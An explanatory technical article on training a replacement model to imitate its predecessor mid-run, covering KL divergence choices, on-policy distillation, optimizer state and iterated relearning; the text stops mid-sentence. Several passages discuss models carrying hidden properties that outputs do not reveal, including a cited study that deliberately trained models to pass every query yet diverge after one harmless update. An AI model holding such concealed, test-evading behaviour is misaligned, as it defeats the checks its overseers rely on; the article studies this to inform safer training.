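# Training a replacement model to imitate its predecessor before training resumes, and what the match certifies

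## What does it mean to replace a model in the middle of training?

Replacing a model in the middle of training means pausing a training run, swapping in a different neural network, and resuming the run. The old network is the predecessor and the new one is the successor. A successor with random weights can't do anything useful yet, and one with a different pretrained base behaves differently from the predecessor, so developers usually add a copying stage before resuming. They draw a sample of inputs, called probe contexts, record the predecessor's outputs on them, and train the successor to produce the same outputs. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation.

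The full procedure has no settled name, but researchers in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) call the copying stage policy distillation. *Practical Policy Distillation for Reinforcement Learning in Radio Access Networks* (2025) describes this as moving what a teacher model has learned into a smaller, simpler student model. The student can learn from a teacher that is still improving or from one that has finished training. In a mid-run replacement, the predecessor is the teacher and the successor is the student, though the successor need not be smaller. The main difference from ordinary distillation is that the successor then goes back into training instead of being deployed.

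### What a training run carries forward

A language model takes a context, such as a question, and assigns a probability to each possible output. In reinforcement learning, this mapping from contexts to probabilities is called a policy. The model's parameters, the numbers inside the network, determine those probabilities, and an update is a small change to the parameters.

The training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone, is an example of how updates work. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports that in each training step the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. Fixed rules scored every answer for correctness and format. The algorithm then computed an advantage for each answer, (r − mean) / standard deviation, where r is the answer's score and the mean and standard deviation come from the scores of all 16 answers to the same question.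 The update made answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. Over 10,400 steps, accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

The next update depends on more than the model's parameters. DeepSeek's training objective also penalised drift from a reference model, an earlier copy of the policy that the company replaced with the latest version every 400 steps. Optimizers, the algorithms that turn gradients into parameter changes, often keep a memory of past gradients. For Adam, a common optimizer, that memory takes up twice as much space as the model, according to *When Is Availability-Aware Training Worth It?* (2026). In *Saving and Loading Models*, part of the documentation for the widely used machine learning library PyTorch, Inkawhich (2018) tells users that the learned parameters are enough to run a model,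 but that resuming its training also requires the optimizer's state.

The learner state is everything that determines the next update. It includes the parameters, the optimizer's memory, the learning-rate schedule, the reference model, any stored data, and in some algorithms a value function, which predicts future reward. The full list can be long. *SOLAR* (Shang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a learning-rate controller for pretraining that can roll a run back after a failure. A rollback restores the weights, the optimizer, the schedule, the numerical-precision settings, the random-number generators on every processor and the position in the data stream. After the researchers deliberately disrupted a run with an eightfold jump in the learning rate and rolled it back, it retraced the undisturbed run to within 3 × 10⁻⁷.

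### Three senses of "the same model"

Two models can have the same outputs, the same parameters, or the same learner state, which includes the parameters and the optimizer's memory. Models with the same learner state therefore have the same parameters, and models with the same parameters and architecture produce the same outputs. The reverse is not true in either case. If a developer saves the weights but loses the optimizer's memory, the restored model produces the same outputs as the original, but its next update will generally differ. Two networks with different parameters can also compute exactly the same outputs.

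Distillation trains the new model only to match the old model's outputs, and the developer checks that match only on a sample. The idea of having "the same parameters" is meaningless if the architecture has changed. With an unchanged architecture, the developer could copy the old parameters, but that would defeat the purpose if the model was being replaced because of something in them.

In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, a survey of AI systems that revise themselves, Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026) distinguish what a system has learned to do from the initialization, objective, data selection and optimization procedure that govern its further learning. In these terms, distillation carries over the learned behaviour but changes the initialization, because all later learning starts from the successor's weights.

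### Why developers replace a model

**A changed architecture.** Developers of large training projects often change the model's design before training ends. OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, trained for ten months while its developers kept changing the code and the game environment. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) point out in *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning* that restarting systems of this size can take weeks or months of computation. OpenAI used "surgery", which converts a trained network into certain larger ones but cannot convert it to an arbitrary new architecture. The team that taught a robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube instead trained its redesigned networks to imitate their predecessors.

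Training can damage a network in ways that don't show in its outputs on familiar data. In *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Igl, Farquhar and colleagues trained image classifiers for 2,500 passes over a dataset and altered the data only during the first 1,000, for example with wrong labels that they gradually corrected. After the remaining 1,500 passes over clean data, accuracy on the training images had hardly suffered, but accuracy on new images was still reduced. Data routinely shifts in reinforcement learning because the policy that collects it keeps changing, so Igl and colleagues proposed iterated relearning, in which a fresh network periodically replaces the old one.

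Language models can also become less efficient at learning as training continues. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained models of 5 million to 314 million parameters on eight languages in rotation. After each rotation, they measured how efficiently a copy of the model learned Vietnamese, which was not one of the eight. Every model eventually got worse at it, the smallest after the first rotation and an 83-million-parameter model after the seventh. They reset the optimizer before each language, so stale optimizer memory cannot be the cause. But these models are tiny by current standards and the decline began later in larger ones, so the experiment does not establish that a frontier model would show it within a normal run. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) describes a related problem at a point that matters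 more in practice, the handoff from supervised fine-tuning to reinforcement learning. Over-trained models produce large gradients there but hardly improve. The paper's remedy is to repair the network, so replacement is not the only option.

**A new base model.** A developer may want to move an acquired skill onto a different pretrained model. *RLiD* (2026) did this between two generations of the Qwen models, which split text into tokens differently. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, a student with 1.5 billion parameters needed 11 to 14 GPU-hours of its own reinforcement learning to succeed 80–86% of the time. After imitating the teacher's successful decisions, the student succeeded on 99.3% to 100% of unseen games. The reinforcement learning that followed took 2.1 to 2.6 GPU-hours and kept its success rate in that range. The student belonged to the older generation, so the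 experiment tested the transfer of a skill, not an upgrade to a newer model.

DeepSeek-R1's training included a looser version of this replacement. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) notes that the model's second round of fine-tuning started from the base model rather than from the checkpoint that reinforcement learning had produced. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), DeepSeek used that checkpoint to build a dataset of about 800,000 samples for this round, and reinforcement learning then resumed. DeepSeek filtered the samples and mixed in general queries, so it was aiming to improve on the checkpoint rather than copy it.

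A developer may fear that the predecessor contains something its outputs do not show, and hope that a fresh network will copy only the outputs. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested this with a language model that had learned English and Korean, and a teacher that had learned only English. They trained two students to imitate the teacher, one starting from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights. Both came to match the teacher almost perfectly. When both were then trained on Korean, the formerly bilingual student learned it quickly, while the fresh one learned it about as slowly as the teacher did. The Korean had survived in the old weights and had not passed into the new ones. This was a favourable case, because the experimenters knew which capability to look for and had a teacher that had never had it.

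### Why the copying comes first

If a replacement model is not first trained to match its predecessor, the run loses the skill it has built up so far. In *FIRE*, Han, Park and colleagues (2026) fully reset image classifiers each time new data arrived, and performance dropped sharply after every reset. They also fully reset a small language model between two stages of pretraining. The reset model did not outperform one that kept its weights, even though the latter had lost some of its ability to learn.

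Replacing a model during reinforcement learning creates a further problem, because the model generates its own training data. Igl and colleagues note that a random policy explores only situations close to the starting point and reaches later ones as it improves. A random network swapped in late in training would therefore not produce late-stage data. Language models face the same difficulty because of the advantage formula. If all 16 answers to a question earn the same score, every r equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from those rewards. If a replacement solves a hard problem once in a thousand attempts, only about 1.6% of its groups of 16 will contain a correct answer, whereas a predecessor that succeeds half the time gets a mixture of right and wrong answers in practically every group.

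Copying a skill can also take far less effort than learning it again. Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, saved the answers that a model wrote during 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, then trained the original base model to imitate them. On Knights and Knaves, a set of logic puzzles, the base model started 71.9 percentage points behind the final model. Repeated training on the answers from the last step alone, a thousandth of the total, cut the gap to 0.9 points. A smaller model trained on school mathematics needed the answers from the last 50 steps to recover most of its performance. Both experiments trained the same base model that reinforcement learning had started from, which is easier than moving the skill into an unfamiliar network. They still support Sheng and colleagues' interpretation that much of the effort in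 reinforcement learning goes into finding better answers and comparatively little into learning from them, so a successor that imitates its predecessor's answers can skip the search.

### Agreement with the predecessor

In AI safety, "alignment" usually means that a system's behaviour fits human intentions or values. When developers align a successor with its predecessor, the word means only that the two models behave alike, so "behavioural match" is a safer term. If the predecessor gets a question wrong three times in ten, a perfectly matched successor does too. If the predecessor flatters users or writes insecure code in some probe context, the successor also learns to do that.

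In the replay experiments, Sheng and colleagues trained the student on saved answers without marking which were correct, and the student took on the ability of whichever version of the model had written them. When they presented the answers in reverse order, latest first, the student's accuracy on a mathematics benchmark rose from about 57% to 70% within 100 updates, then fell back to about 57% as it trained on answers from earlier, weaker versions.

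The successor therefore has to stop imitating at some point if it is to improve. Agarwal and colleagues found that keeping a student close to an imperfect teacher can limit how good the student becomes, and they recommend gradually reducing the student's reliance on the teacher during training.

### The two claims

Write P(y | x) for the probability that the predecessor gives to output y in context x, and S(y | x) for the successor's probability. The probe distribution is the source from which the developer draws the probe contexts. Someone who reports that the successor matches may mean either of two things:

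1. The models behave alike now. On contexts from the probe distribution, S(y | x) is close to P(y | x).
2. The models will respond alike to later updates. If both go through the same further training, the two models that come out will again be close.

A developer can test the claim about present behaviour on new probe contexts that were not used in the matching. The claim about later updates concerns training that has not happened yet, possibly on data that nobody has chosen yet. It is the stronger claim, because it covers present behaviour as the case of zero further updates. Models that match now may therefore still diverge later, as the students of Lee and colleagues did after agreeing almost perfectly until the training on Korean began.

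The claim a developer needs depends on why they replaced the model. After a change of architecture, the developer usually hopes that training will continue at least as well as before. If the old network was worn or suspected of having a hidden property, the developer wants the successor to match it now but respond differently to later training, since replacing it would be pointless if the successor responded in exactly the same way.

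In *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in safety testing, between a model that avoids forbidden outputs today and one that still avoids them after an update. They proved that two models can give identical outputs to every possible query but behave differently after a single training step on harmless data, so querying them beforehand cannot reveal the difference. They also deliberately trained language models to behave this way, which shows that such a divergence is possible but not how often it arises by accident.

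Models can also drift apart unintentionally. Before turning to imitation, Sheng and colleagues tried to repeat a reinforcement-learning run by starting from the same base model and applying the same update rule to the same saved answers and rewards in the same order. The copy would have matched the original at every step if the arithmetic had been perfectly deterministic. Instead, its accuracy rose at first and then fell to nearly zero by step 100. They trace the collapse to small discrepancies, such as numerical ones, and to a term in the update that pushes the copy away from the model that generated the answers once the two differ even slightly. A successor that generates its own answers is not subject to that particular push, but it always starts out different from its predecessor if it was made by distillation, whereas these two models started out identical.

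## How is the new model trained to match the old one?

The whole replacement takes seven steps:

1. Freeze the predecessor. The developer saves a checkpoint and stops updating it, so that the target stays still.
2. Choose the probe contexts and keep some of them out of training, as held-out probe contexts.
3. Record the predecessor's outputs on the probe contexts, either as written answers or as probabilities.
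4. Train the successor on the remaining contexts until its outputs are close to the recorded ones.
5. Compare the two models on the held-out contexts. If the gap is too wide, train for longer or add contexts.
6. Put the successor in the predecessor's place in the training run.
7. Resume the run, after deciding what to do about the optimizer's memory and the other parts of the learner state that the successor did not inherit.

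In practice, procedures don't always follow this order strictly. Some generate new contexts throughout step 4, and some keep training the predecessor while the successor copies it.

### Measuring the gap

The usual measure of the gap between two sets of probabilities is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which comes in two directions:

- Forward KL = Σ P(y | x) ln [P(y | x) / S(y | x)]
- Reverse KL = Σ S(y | x) ln [S(y | x) / P(y | x)]

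P and S are again the predecessor's and successor's probabilities, and the sums run over all possible outputs y. Either divergence is zero only when the models agree exactly. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so in practice y is the next token and x is the prompt plus everything written so far. The developer averages the divergence over many contexts.

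Suppose the predecessor gives three outputs probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the successor gives them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Forward KL is 0.7 ln(0.7/0.6) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.1), which is 0.108 − 0.081 + 0, or about 0.027 nats. Reverse KL is about 0.029 nats. A third measure, total variation, is half the sum of the absolute differences, here (0.1 + 0.1 + 0)/2 = 0.1. It is the easiest to interpret because it is the largest difference between the probabilities the two models give to any set of outputs.

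The two KL directions penalise different mistakes. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) explains that forward KL penalises a student for giving low probability to anything the teacher is likely to produce. Reverse KL penalises a student for producing what the teacher rarely would, but does not directly penalise it for never producing some of the teacher's likely outputs. If the predecessor splits its probability evenly between two outputs and the successor gives them 0.99 and 0.01, forward KL is 1.61 nats and reverse KL is 0.64. If the two models' distributions are swapped, forward KL is 0.64 nats and reverse KL is 1.61.

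The directions also produce different updates. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, 2026) derives the gradients for the scores that a network converts into probabilities. For forward KL, the gradient for each output is S − P. For reverse KL, it is S × (ln(S/P) − D), where D is the reverse KL. In the three-output example, the two gradients are nearly the same, at (−0.1, 0.1, 0) for forward KL and (−0.110, 0.113, −0.003) for reverse KL. In the two-output example, the gradient for the neglected output is −0.49 for forward KL but only −0.045 for reverse KL. Reverse KL is therefore slow to restore an output that the successor almost never produces.

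*Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (Zucchet and Linderman, 2026) shows that the near-agreement in the first example holds whenever two models are close on every context. Forward and reverse KL then produce the same updates to first order. A fresh successor starts far from its predecessor, so the choice of divergence matters early in training, and it continues to matter if the successor is too small to copy the predecessor exactly.

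They also prove that once training with forward KL has converged, the student's average entropy, a measure of how varied its outputs are, exceeds the teacher's by exactly the remaining forward KL. Reverse KL usually lowers entropy. The difference matters because the successor will soon return to reinforcement learning, where entropy affects how widely a model explores.

### What to record from the predecessor

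The simplest record is text. The predecessor writes answers, and the successor learns to predict each token of them. This is equivalent on average to minimizing forward KL, because the answers are sampled from the predecessor's probabilities. But each answer shows only one token at each position, so the successor needs many samples to learn, for example, that the predecessor would have written a different token a fifth of the time.

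Full probabilities remove that noise but take up a lot of storage. *Sparse Logit Sampling* (Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues, 2025) estimates that storing them for a trillion tokens would take 128 petabytes with the vocabulary of Llama 3, a family of open models from Meta. Running the teacher alongside the student avoids storing them, but in the paper's tests it made training 1.7 to 2.6 times slower than training from a compact stored record.

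A common shortcut is to keep only the predecessor's k most likely tokens at each position, which biases the target. Let P and S be the probabilities that the predecessor and successor give a token, and let m be the predecessor's total probability for the kept tokens. Anshumann and colleagues prove that the gradient for each kept token becomes m × S − P, so training settles where S = P/m, and every other token is pushed towards zero. If a developer keeps the top two outputs of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), then m is 0.9 and the successor moves towards (0.78, 0.22, 0). The successor becomes overconfident about the likely outputs and stops producing the third. This harms a successor that will return to reinforcement learning, because rewards can reinforce only answers that the model sometimes writes.

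Training on only the teacher's most likely tokens can be worse than having no teacher. Anshumann and colleagues trained language models of 300 million parameters with a teacher ten times larger. Training on the teacher's full probabilities gave a prediction loss of 2.75. Keeping only its top 12 tokens gave 2.87, which was worse than the 2.81 of a model trained on the same kind of text without a teacher.

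Their remedy is to draw tokens at random from the teacher's probabilities instead of taking the most likely ones, which gives a target that is correct on average. With about 12 distinct tokens per position, the loss was again 2.75, and the gradient was within 4 degrees of the full-probability gradient, compared with 58 degrees for the top 12 tokens. Another fix, which takes less compute, adds a "ghost" token that holds all the discarded probability. This corrects the targets for the likely tokens but doesn't show the student how the discarded probability is divided among the other tokens.

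In *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation*, Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead rescale both models' probabilities to sum to one over the teacher's top tokens. This avoids the inflated target, but the loss places no direct limit on how much probability the student gives to all other tokens. Their students were already competent language models, whereas a successor with random weights would need some other training signal to learn that most tokens are wrong in most places.

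### When the two models split text differently

If the predecessor and successor have different tokenizers, they split text into tokens differently, so their token probabilities are not directly comparable. Fu and colleagues describe this problem with a marker that opens a model's reasoning. The teacher and student models both split the marker into three tokens, but in different places, so the teacher gives the student's first token a low probability even though both are writing the same text. Leaving such markers out of the loss raised the student's average score on mathematics benchmarks from 36.4 to 40.7.

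Training on written answers works even when the two models have different tokenizers, because the successor's tokenizer can split the text again. To use probabilities as well, a developer can compare stretches of text instead of single tokens. Minixhofer, Vulić and Ponti (2025), in *Universal Cross-Tokenizer Distillation via Approximate Likelihood Matching*, find stretches that begin and end at the same place under both tokenizers. They multiply the token probabilities within each stretch and train the student to match the teacher's product. They can't list every stretch that might have appeared instead, so they compare only two possibilities, this stretch or anything else.

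The way a tokenizer splits text can also reveal what comes next. If the vocabulary has a token for "World", text split into "Hello" and "Worl" cannot continue with a "d", because the tokenizer would then have used the longer token. Minixhofer and colleagues correct for this by including the probability that a word boundary follows the stretch of text.

How well the method works depends on how different the tokenizers are. Moving a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to the Qwen2 tokenizer lowered its average benchmark score from 59.3 to 58.6, while moving it to single bytes lowered the score to 52.0.

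### Where the contexts come from

A developer can draw probe contexts from a fixed collection, from the predecessor's own runs, or from the successor's runs. A fixed collection takes few resources and can be reused, and it can include situations that neither model would reach on its own. But it may miss situations that the training run has reached. The predecessor's recent runs cover those, and the developer may already have them saved.

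In both cases the successor trains on histories that it did not write. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* describes the resulting problem of compounding error, which is worst in long answers. If a student makes an early mistake that its teacher never makes, it has to continue from a context that its training did not cover, where further mistakes are more likely.

On-policy distillation addresses this by taking contexts from the student's own runs. The student writes an answer, and the teacher computes the probability P it would have given each token. The update uses ln P − ln S as the token's advantage, where S is the student's probability, so tokens that the teacher was more likely than the student to write become more likely. The teacher only has to read the answer, which takes much less GPU time than writing one. Thinking Machines Lab quotes results from the Qwen team, whose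 8-billion-parameter student reached 74.4% on AIME 2024 after 1,800 GPU-hours of on-policy distillation. Reinforcement learning from the same starting point reached 67.6% after 17,920 GPU-hours.

The token-by-token advantage ignores how a token affects the rest of the answer. Fu and colleagues show that this makes the update a biased estimate of the gradient of the KL divergence between whole answers. But the bound on the estimate's worst-case variance grows with the square of the answer's length instead of the fourth power, so developers generally accept the bias.

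Large developers already use the method to combine models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training separate specialists in areas such as mathematics and coding, then using on-policy distillation to merge them into one model. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes merging twelve specialists this way, using full probabilities. Zhang (2026), in *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation*, also lists checkpoints from earlier training stages among the teachers in use, which is closer to replacing a model mid-run.

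The successor's own contexts may not always be worth the extra computation. Piskorz and colleagues varied the source of the contexts separately from the direction of the KL divergence, using 8-billion-parameter teachers and 1-billion-parameter students on three reasoning tasks. The best average accuracy was 72% with the student's contexts and 73% with the teacher's. The direction of the KL divergence mattered more. Students trained with forward KL scored 71–73% in every setting, while those trained with reverse KL scored from 35% to 72% and generally needed their own contexts to do well. Students trained on their own contexts did better on a harder version of an arithmetic task, but that lead did not reliably persist after a later round of reinforcement learning.

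In a side experiment, Piskorz and colleagues told the teacher to reason in Spanish and checked whether the student picked up the habit. With reverse KL on its own contexts, the student mostly kept reasoning in English, whereas every other combination passed on the Spanish almost completely. They suggest that when the student has begun in English, the teacher also assigns high probability to continuing in English, so the two largely agree from that point on. They see this as a possible way to keep a teacher's incidental style out of a student. In a replacement model, the same result would mean that the successor had failed to copy one of its predecessor's most obvious habits.

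### When the teacher is out of its depth

The successor's runs also contain histories that the predecessor would never produce, and the predecessor's probabilities may be a poor guide in those cases. Fu and colleagues show a student stuck in a repetition loop. The teacher also gives high probability to another repetition at each repeated token, so the loss does little to discourage the loop.

In *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter base model with a 4-billion-parameter teacher. By the end, 99.4% of the student's answers on competition mathematics hit the length limit and 38% were severely repetitive, compared with 2.1% and none of the teacher's. The result shows that a teacher can assign high probability, token by token, to text that it would almost never generate. This counts against Thinking Machines Lab's earlier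 claim that reverse KL is "unhackable" because a low value always corresponds to behaviour that is probable under the teacher.

If the student matched the teacher exactly at every token, it would enter loops as rarely as the teacher does. With an imperfect match, it may loop more often. An average over tokens can hide this, because a long loop adds thousands of tokens on which the models agree and only a few on which they disagree. The held-out test in step 5 should therefore also compare complete answers, for example by their length and how often they repeat text.

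Accuracy can also fall while the KL divergence is falling. In *Correcting or Continuing?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained students only on problems the students often got wrong. The divergence from the teacher kept shrinking, but accuracy fell in all eight configurations they counted. The main test had only 30 problems and results varied widely between runs, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size. The same procedure improved a weaker student on easier problems. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) offers a likely reason for the drop: a teacher reaches the right answer less often when it has to continue a longer wrong beginning. The method in that paper trains on all of a correct answer but only on the opening of a wrong one.

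A simpler precaution is to exclude answers that hit the length limit from training, which raised average accuracy by 3 percentage points for Cui and colleagues. Training the student on written answers first also prevented the collapse. Thinking Machines Lab starts with the same kind of training, because reverse KL has little effect on tokens that the student never writes. *Warmup-Distill* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a different warm-up. The teacher takes over a student's answer at the first token where the two differ sharply, and the student learns to favour the rewritten version. This method brought small but fairly consistent gains across several distillation methods. A sensible order for a fresh successor is therefore to start with forward KL on the predecessor's runs and move to the successor's own runs once its answers resemble the predecessor's.

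For agents, which act over many turns using tools, *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay* (Liao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) offers a compromise. The method stops a recorded teacher run partway and has the student choose the next action. The teacher scores that action, which is never executed. Early turns are sampled more often because student and teacher histories have had less time to diverge. Accuracy was similar to or better than with full on-policy distillation, each run was at least four times faster, and student training needed no tool calls. *Collect for Coverage, Replay with Evidence* (2026) describes a variant that stores histories from fixed snapshots of a model. A developer replacing an agent partway through reinforcement learning could reuse the predecessor's recorded runs in the same way.

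### The loss used in iterated relearning

The loss that Igl and colleagues use in iterated relearning does more than match outputs. It has four terms:

L = α₁ L_policy + α₂ L_value + L_PG + λ L_TD

- L_policy is the forward KL divergence from predecessor to successor, averaged over the situations that the predecessor encounters.
- L_value is the squared difference between the two models' value functions.
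- L_PG is a reinforcement-learning term for the policy. It makes an action more likely if the outcome was better than the successor's value function predicted.
- L_TD is a reinforcement-learning term for the value function. It is the square of the prediction error r + γV(s′) − V(s), where r is the reward received, V(s) and V(s′) are the predicted values before and after the action, and γ is a discount on future reward.

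The predecessor chose the actions in the data, so the two reinforcement-learning terms weight each action by S/P, the successor's probability of taking it divided by the predecessor's. Igl and colleagues included these terms because the matching losses never quite reach zero, and the remaining mismatch can lower performance when the successor replaces the predecessor. Training the successor on reward before the swap reduces or removes this drop.

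The weights α₁ and α₂ start at 1 and 0.5 and fall steadily to zero over the copying stage, while λ stays fixed. (For one set of games, the appendix has α₂ rising from 0.5 to 1 instead.) By the time of the swap, the successor is therefore no longer being trained to imitate its predecessor's policy and is already learning from reward. It may have moved away from its predecessor, so this loss suits a developer who wants uninterrupted progress better than one who needs the closest possible copy.

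The method comes in two versions. In the sequential version, the predecessor stops training and the successor learns from its most recent stored data. This data stays fixed, but it takes up memory and some of it is out of date. The successor overfits if the store is too small, while a store that is too large includes situations the predecessor no longer meets. In the parallel version, both models train on each new batch, the predecessor by reinforcement learning and the successor with the combined loss. The predecessor changes while the successor is copying it, though far less than it would over a whole training run, and the copying needs no extra data. Both versions performed about equally well, and Igl and colleagues mostly used the parallel one because it was easier to tune.

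The researchers lengthened the copying phase until the swap caused no drop in performance. In the ProcGen video games, they increased it in steps of 10 million frames and settled on 70 million. The right length can change during a run. In a box-pushing puzzle, a length that worked early on became too short once the policy had grown more complex, while doubling it from the start slowed learning. The rule is practical, but it compares only scores, so a successor could pass by earning the same reward with different outputs.

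### What output matching leaves behind

Before resuming, the developer has to make a separate choice about each part of the learner state that output matching does not transfer.

| Part of the learner state | Why matching outputs does not transfer it | Choices on resuming |
|---|---|---|
| Optimizer memory | It summarises past gradients for the predecessor's parameters | Start empty, or keep the memory built up during distillation |
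| Learning-rate schedule | It is a setting of the run, not of the model | Continue from the old position, or raise the rate and let it decay again |
| Reference model | It is a separate saved policy | Keep the old reference, or use the predecessor or the new successor |
| Value function | It predicts reward, not outputs | Distil it with its own loss, keep the old one if it is a separate network, or retrain it |
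| Stored data | It came from the predecessor's behaviour | Keep it and correct for the difference between the models, or collect new data |

The optimizer's state is the hardest part to carry over. Adam keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of the gradient and one of its square. If the architecture changes, the old averages have no matching parameters. If the architecture is the same but the weights are fresh, the developer can copy the averages, but they describe gradients measured at different weights. The averages built up during distillation match the successor's parameters, but they reflect gradients of the imitation loss. Resetting the averages to zero avoids these mismatches, but the first few updates then rest on very little gradient history, so a low initial learning rate is prudent.

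The learning rate also affects how much a model's other behaviour changes. When Piskorz and colleagues distilled students at a rate of 0.00001, average scores on seven unrelated benchmarks moved by at most 1.3 percentage points. At five times that rate, they fell by 11 to 14 points. These figures come from distillation rather than a resumed run, but they suggest that a developer who restarts the schedule at a high rate could quickly lose the match on behaviour that the new training does not cover.

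The penalty measures how far the successor drifts from a reference model. If the reference is the successor as it was when distillation ended, the penalty starts at zero and discourages any movement from that point, including corrections of copying errors. Cui and colleagues used this kind of reference, the student's own starting point, with a small penalty weight of 0.001. If the reference is the predecessor, the penalty keeps pulling the successor towards it, so the copying never entirely stops, and the penalty's weight sets how strongly it continues. Thinking Machines Lab notes that on-policy distillation can be a one-line change to reinforcement-learning code that already has such a penalty, with the teacher substituted for the reference model. An older reference with a different tokenizer would need the same workaround as a teacher whose tokenizer differs.

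Some algorithms, such as the one used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, have no value function to transfer, so the successor can compute advantages from its own answers immediately. When an algorithm does have a value function, any error in it carries directly into the advantage, r + γV(s′) − V(s). A successor with perfectly matched outputs but an untrained value function would therefore begin by reinforcing some of the wrong actions, so iterated relearning gives the value function its own matching loss. A developer who has not matched the value function can hold the successor's policy fixed after the swap and train only the value function until its predictions settle.

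## Where has this been done, and how did training go on?

The clearest examples come from reinforcement learning in games and simulators, where researchers have replaced whole networks and continued training. Developers of large language models more often keep the weights and replace part of the network, or use an old checkpoint as a teacher.

### Fresh networks in iterated relearning

Iterated relearning, in which a fresh network of the same design periodically replaces the current one, comes closest to the full procedure. Igl and colleagues proposed it after finding that altered data early in training left image classifiers less accurate on new images. Test error was 14.8% for a network trained on clean data throughout, 16.8% for one that began with wrong labels redrawn at random on every pass, 19.2% for one that began with fixed wrong labels, and 23.4% for one that began with a small part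 of the dataset and received the rest gradually. All four misclassified only about 0.2% of the training images.

The researchers then trained fresh networks to reproduce the damaged networks' predictions on the training images, without using the true labels. These students recovered the test accuracy of a network trained on clean data, so they agreed with their teachers on the training images but disagreed on many others. The students recovered this accuracy because a teacher that is wrong on 0.2% of the training images provides almost exactly the true labels, so they were in effect training on clean data from the start. Reinforcement learning has no true labels, and the predecessor's actions are the best substitute.

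Igl and colleagues attribute the damage to "legacy features", aspects of the input that a network learned to rely on early and tends to keep relying on, even when later data would support something better. To test this, they trained networks on flawed data and then on clean data, and measured how useful the early features were by retraining only the last layer. Early features that supported about 30% accuracy on clean data did little lasting harm. Features that supported about 60% led to a marked drop in final accuracy, apparently because they were good enough to keep. The networks with nearly useless early features recovered well, which counts against the idea that early training had simply made the networks less able to change.

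In reinforcement learning, the researchers added relearning to PPO, a widely used algorithm, and compared it with PPO alone:

- **Multiroom.** The agent crosses one to four randomly arranged rooms to reach a goal. Relearning raised its returns, with a larger advantage on layouts with more rooms.
- **Boxoban.** The agent moves boxes onto targets. It learned much faster with relearning.
- **ProcGen.** Agents train on 500 levels of a video game and are tested on levels they have never seen. Relearning improved the average test score over six games. In one of them, Climber, it did so without improving the training score, while in BigFish both scores rose.

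All the ProcGen agents also used weight decay, a standard remedy for overfitting, so the gain from relearning came on top of any gain from weight decay. But the researchers left out games where agents already generalised well or where generalisation hardly improved during training, so the average gain may be larger than a developer would see on an arbitrary game.

Performance did not drop at the swap, because the researchers had tuned the copying stage to prevent it. The runs then went better than runs that kept the old network, which shows that a successor can match its predecessor's outputs and still generalise or learn differently.

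This result is limited evidence. The successor had already trained on reward before the swap, so it was not a pure copy, and performance fell when the researchers removed the reward terms. The test scores also don't separate any difference in how the successor behaves on unseen levels right after the swap from any difference in how it learns afterwards. Distillation might also help for reasons unrelated to legacy features. Igl and colleagues cite earlier work in which students outperformed teachers of the same architecture even though the data never changed. That would change the explanation of the gain, but the successor would still not be equivalent to the network it replaced.

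### Moving to a larger network or a different algorithm

Other researchers wanted to change the agent's design without losing what it had learned. Schmitt, Hudson and colleagues (2018), in *Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a small agent with two convolutional layers to teach a large one with 15. The agents trained on DMLab-30, a set of 30 tasks in three-dimensional environments, with scores scaled so that 100 is human performance. The student acted for itself and trained on this loss:

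L = L_RL + λ H(P, S)

L_RL is the ordinary reinforcement-learning loss. H(P, S) is the cross-entropy between the teacher's and student's policies, which has the same gradient for the student as forward KL. The weight λ sets how strongly the student imitates the teacher. In kickstarting, the student starts with random weights and learns from reward and from the teacher at the same time. There is no separate copying stage, and so no swap at which to measure a drop in performance.

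The small teacher scored 39.7 after 10 billion frames. The large student reached about that level after 1 billion frames and scored 56.9 after 10 billion, compared with 51.9 for a large agent trained from scratch. The student's frame counts exclude the teacher's training, which is reasonable for a developer who already has a teacher.

The student had to stop imitating its teacher to score this high. An automatic search over training settings reduced λ, the weight on imitation, almost to zero by 2 billion frames. When Schmitt and colleagues held λ constant at 1 or 2, the student finished at about 41, barely above its teacher. Reducing λ from 1 to 0 over 2 billion frames gave 60.8. Reducing it from 2 to 0 over 4 billion frames gave 50.3, slightly worse than training without a teacher.

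In another experiment, the student learned from several teachers, each an expert on one task, and reached 73.8. One task required the agent to remember the layout of a maze after being moved to a new starting point. An agent trained from scratch never learned to do this, but the student did, although its teacher supplied only action probabilities. Training a network to match outputs can therefore make it develop an internal ability, provided that it cannot predict the outputs without that ability.

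Agarwal and colleagues tried a harder transfer, from a teacher policy to a student agent that learns action values. An action value is an estimate of the future reward from taking an action, and the agent favors actions with higher values. The teacher had trained on ten Atari games for 400 million frames. The student had 10 million frames and stopped imitating after 6 million. On a scale where a random agent scores 0 and the teacher scores 1, a student trained from scratch reached about 0.39.

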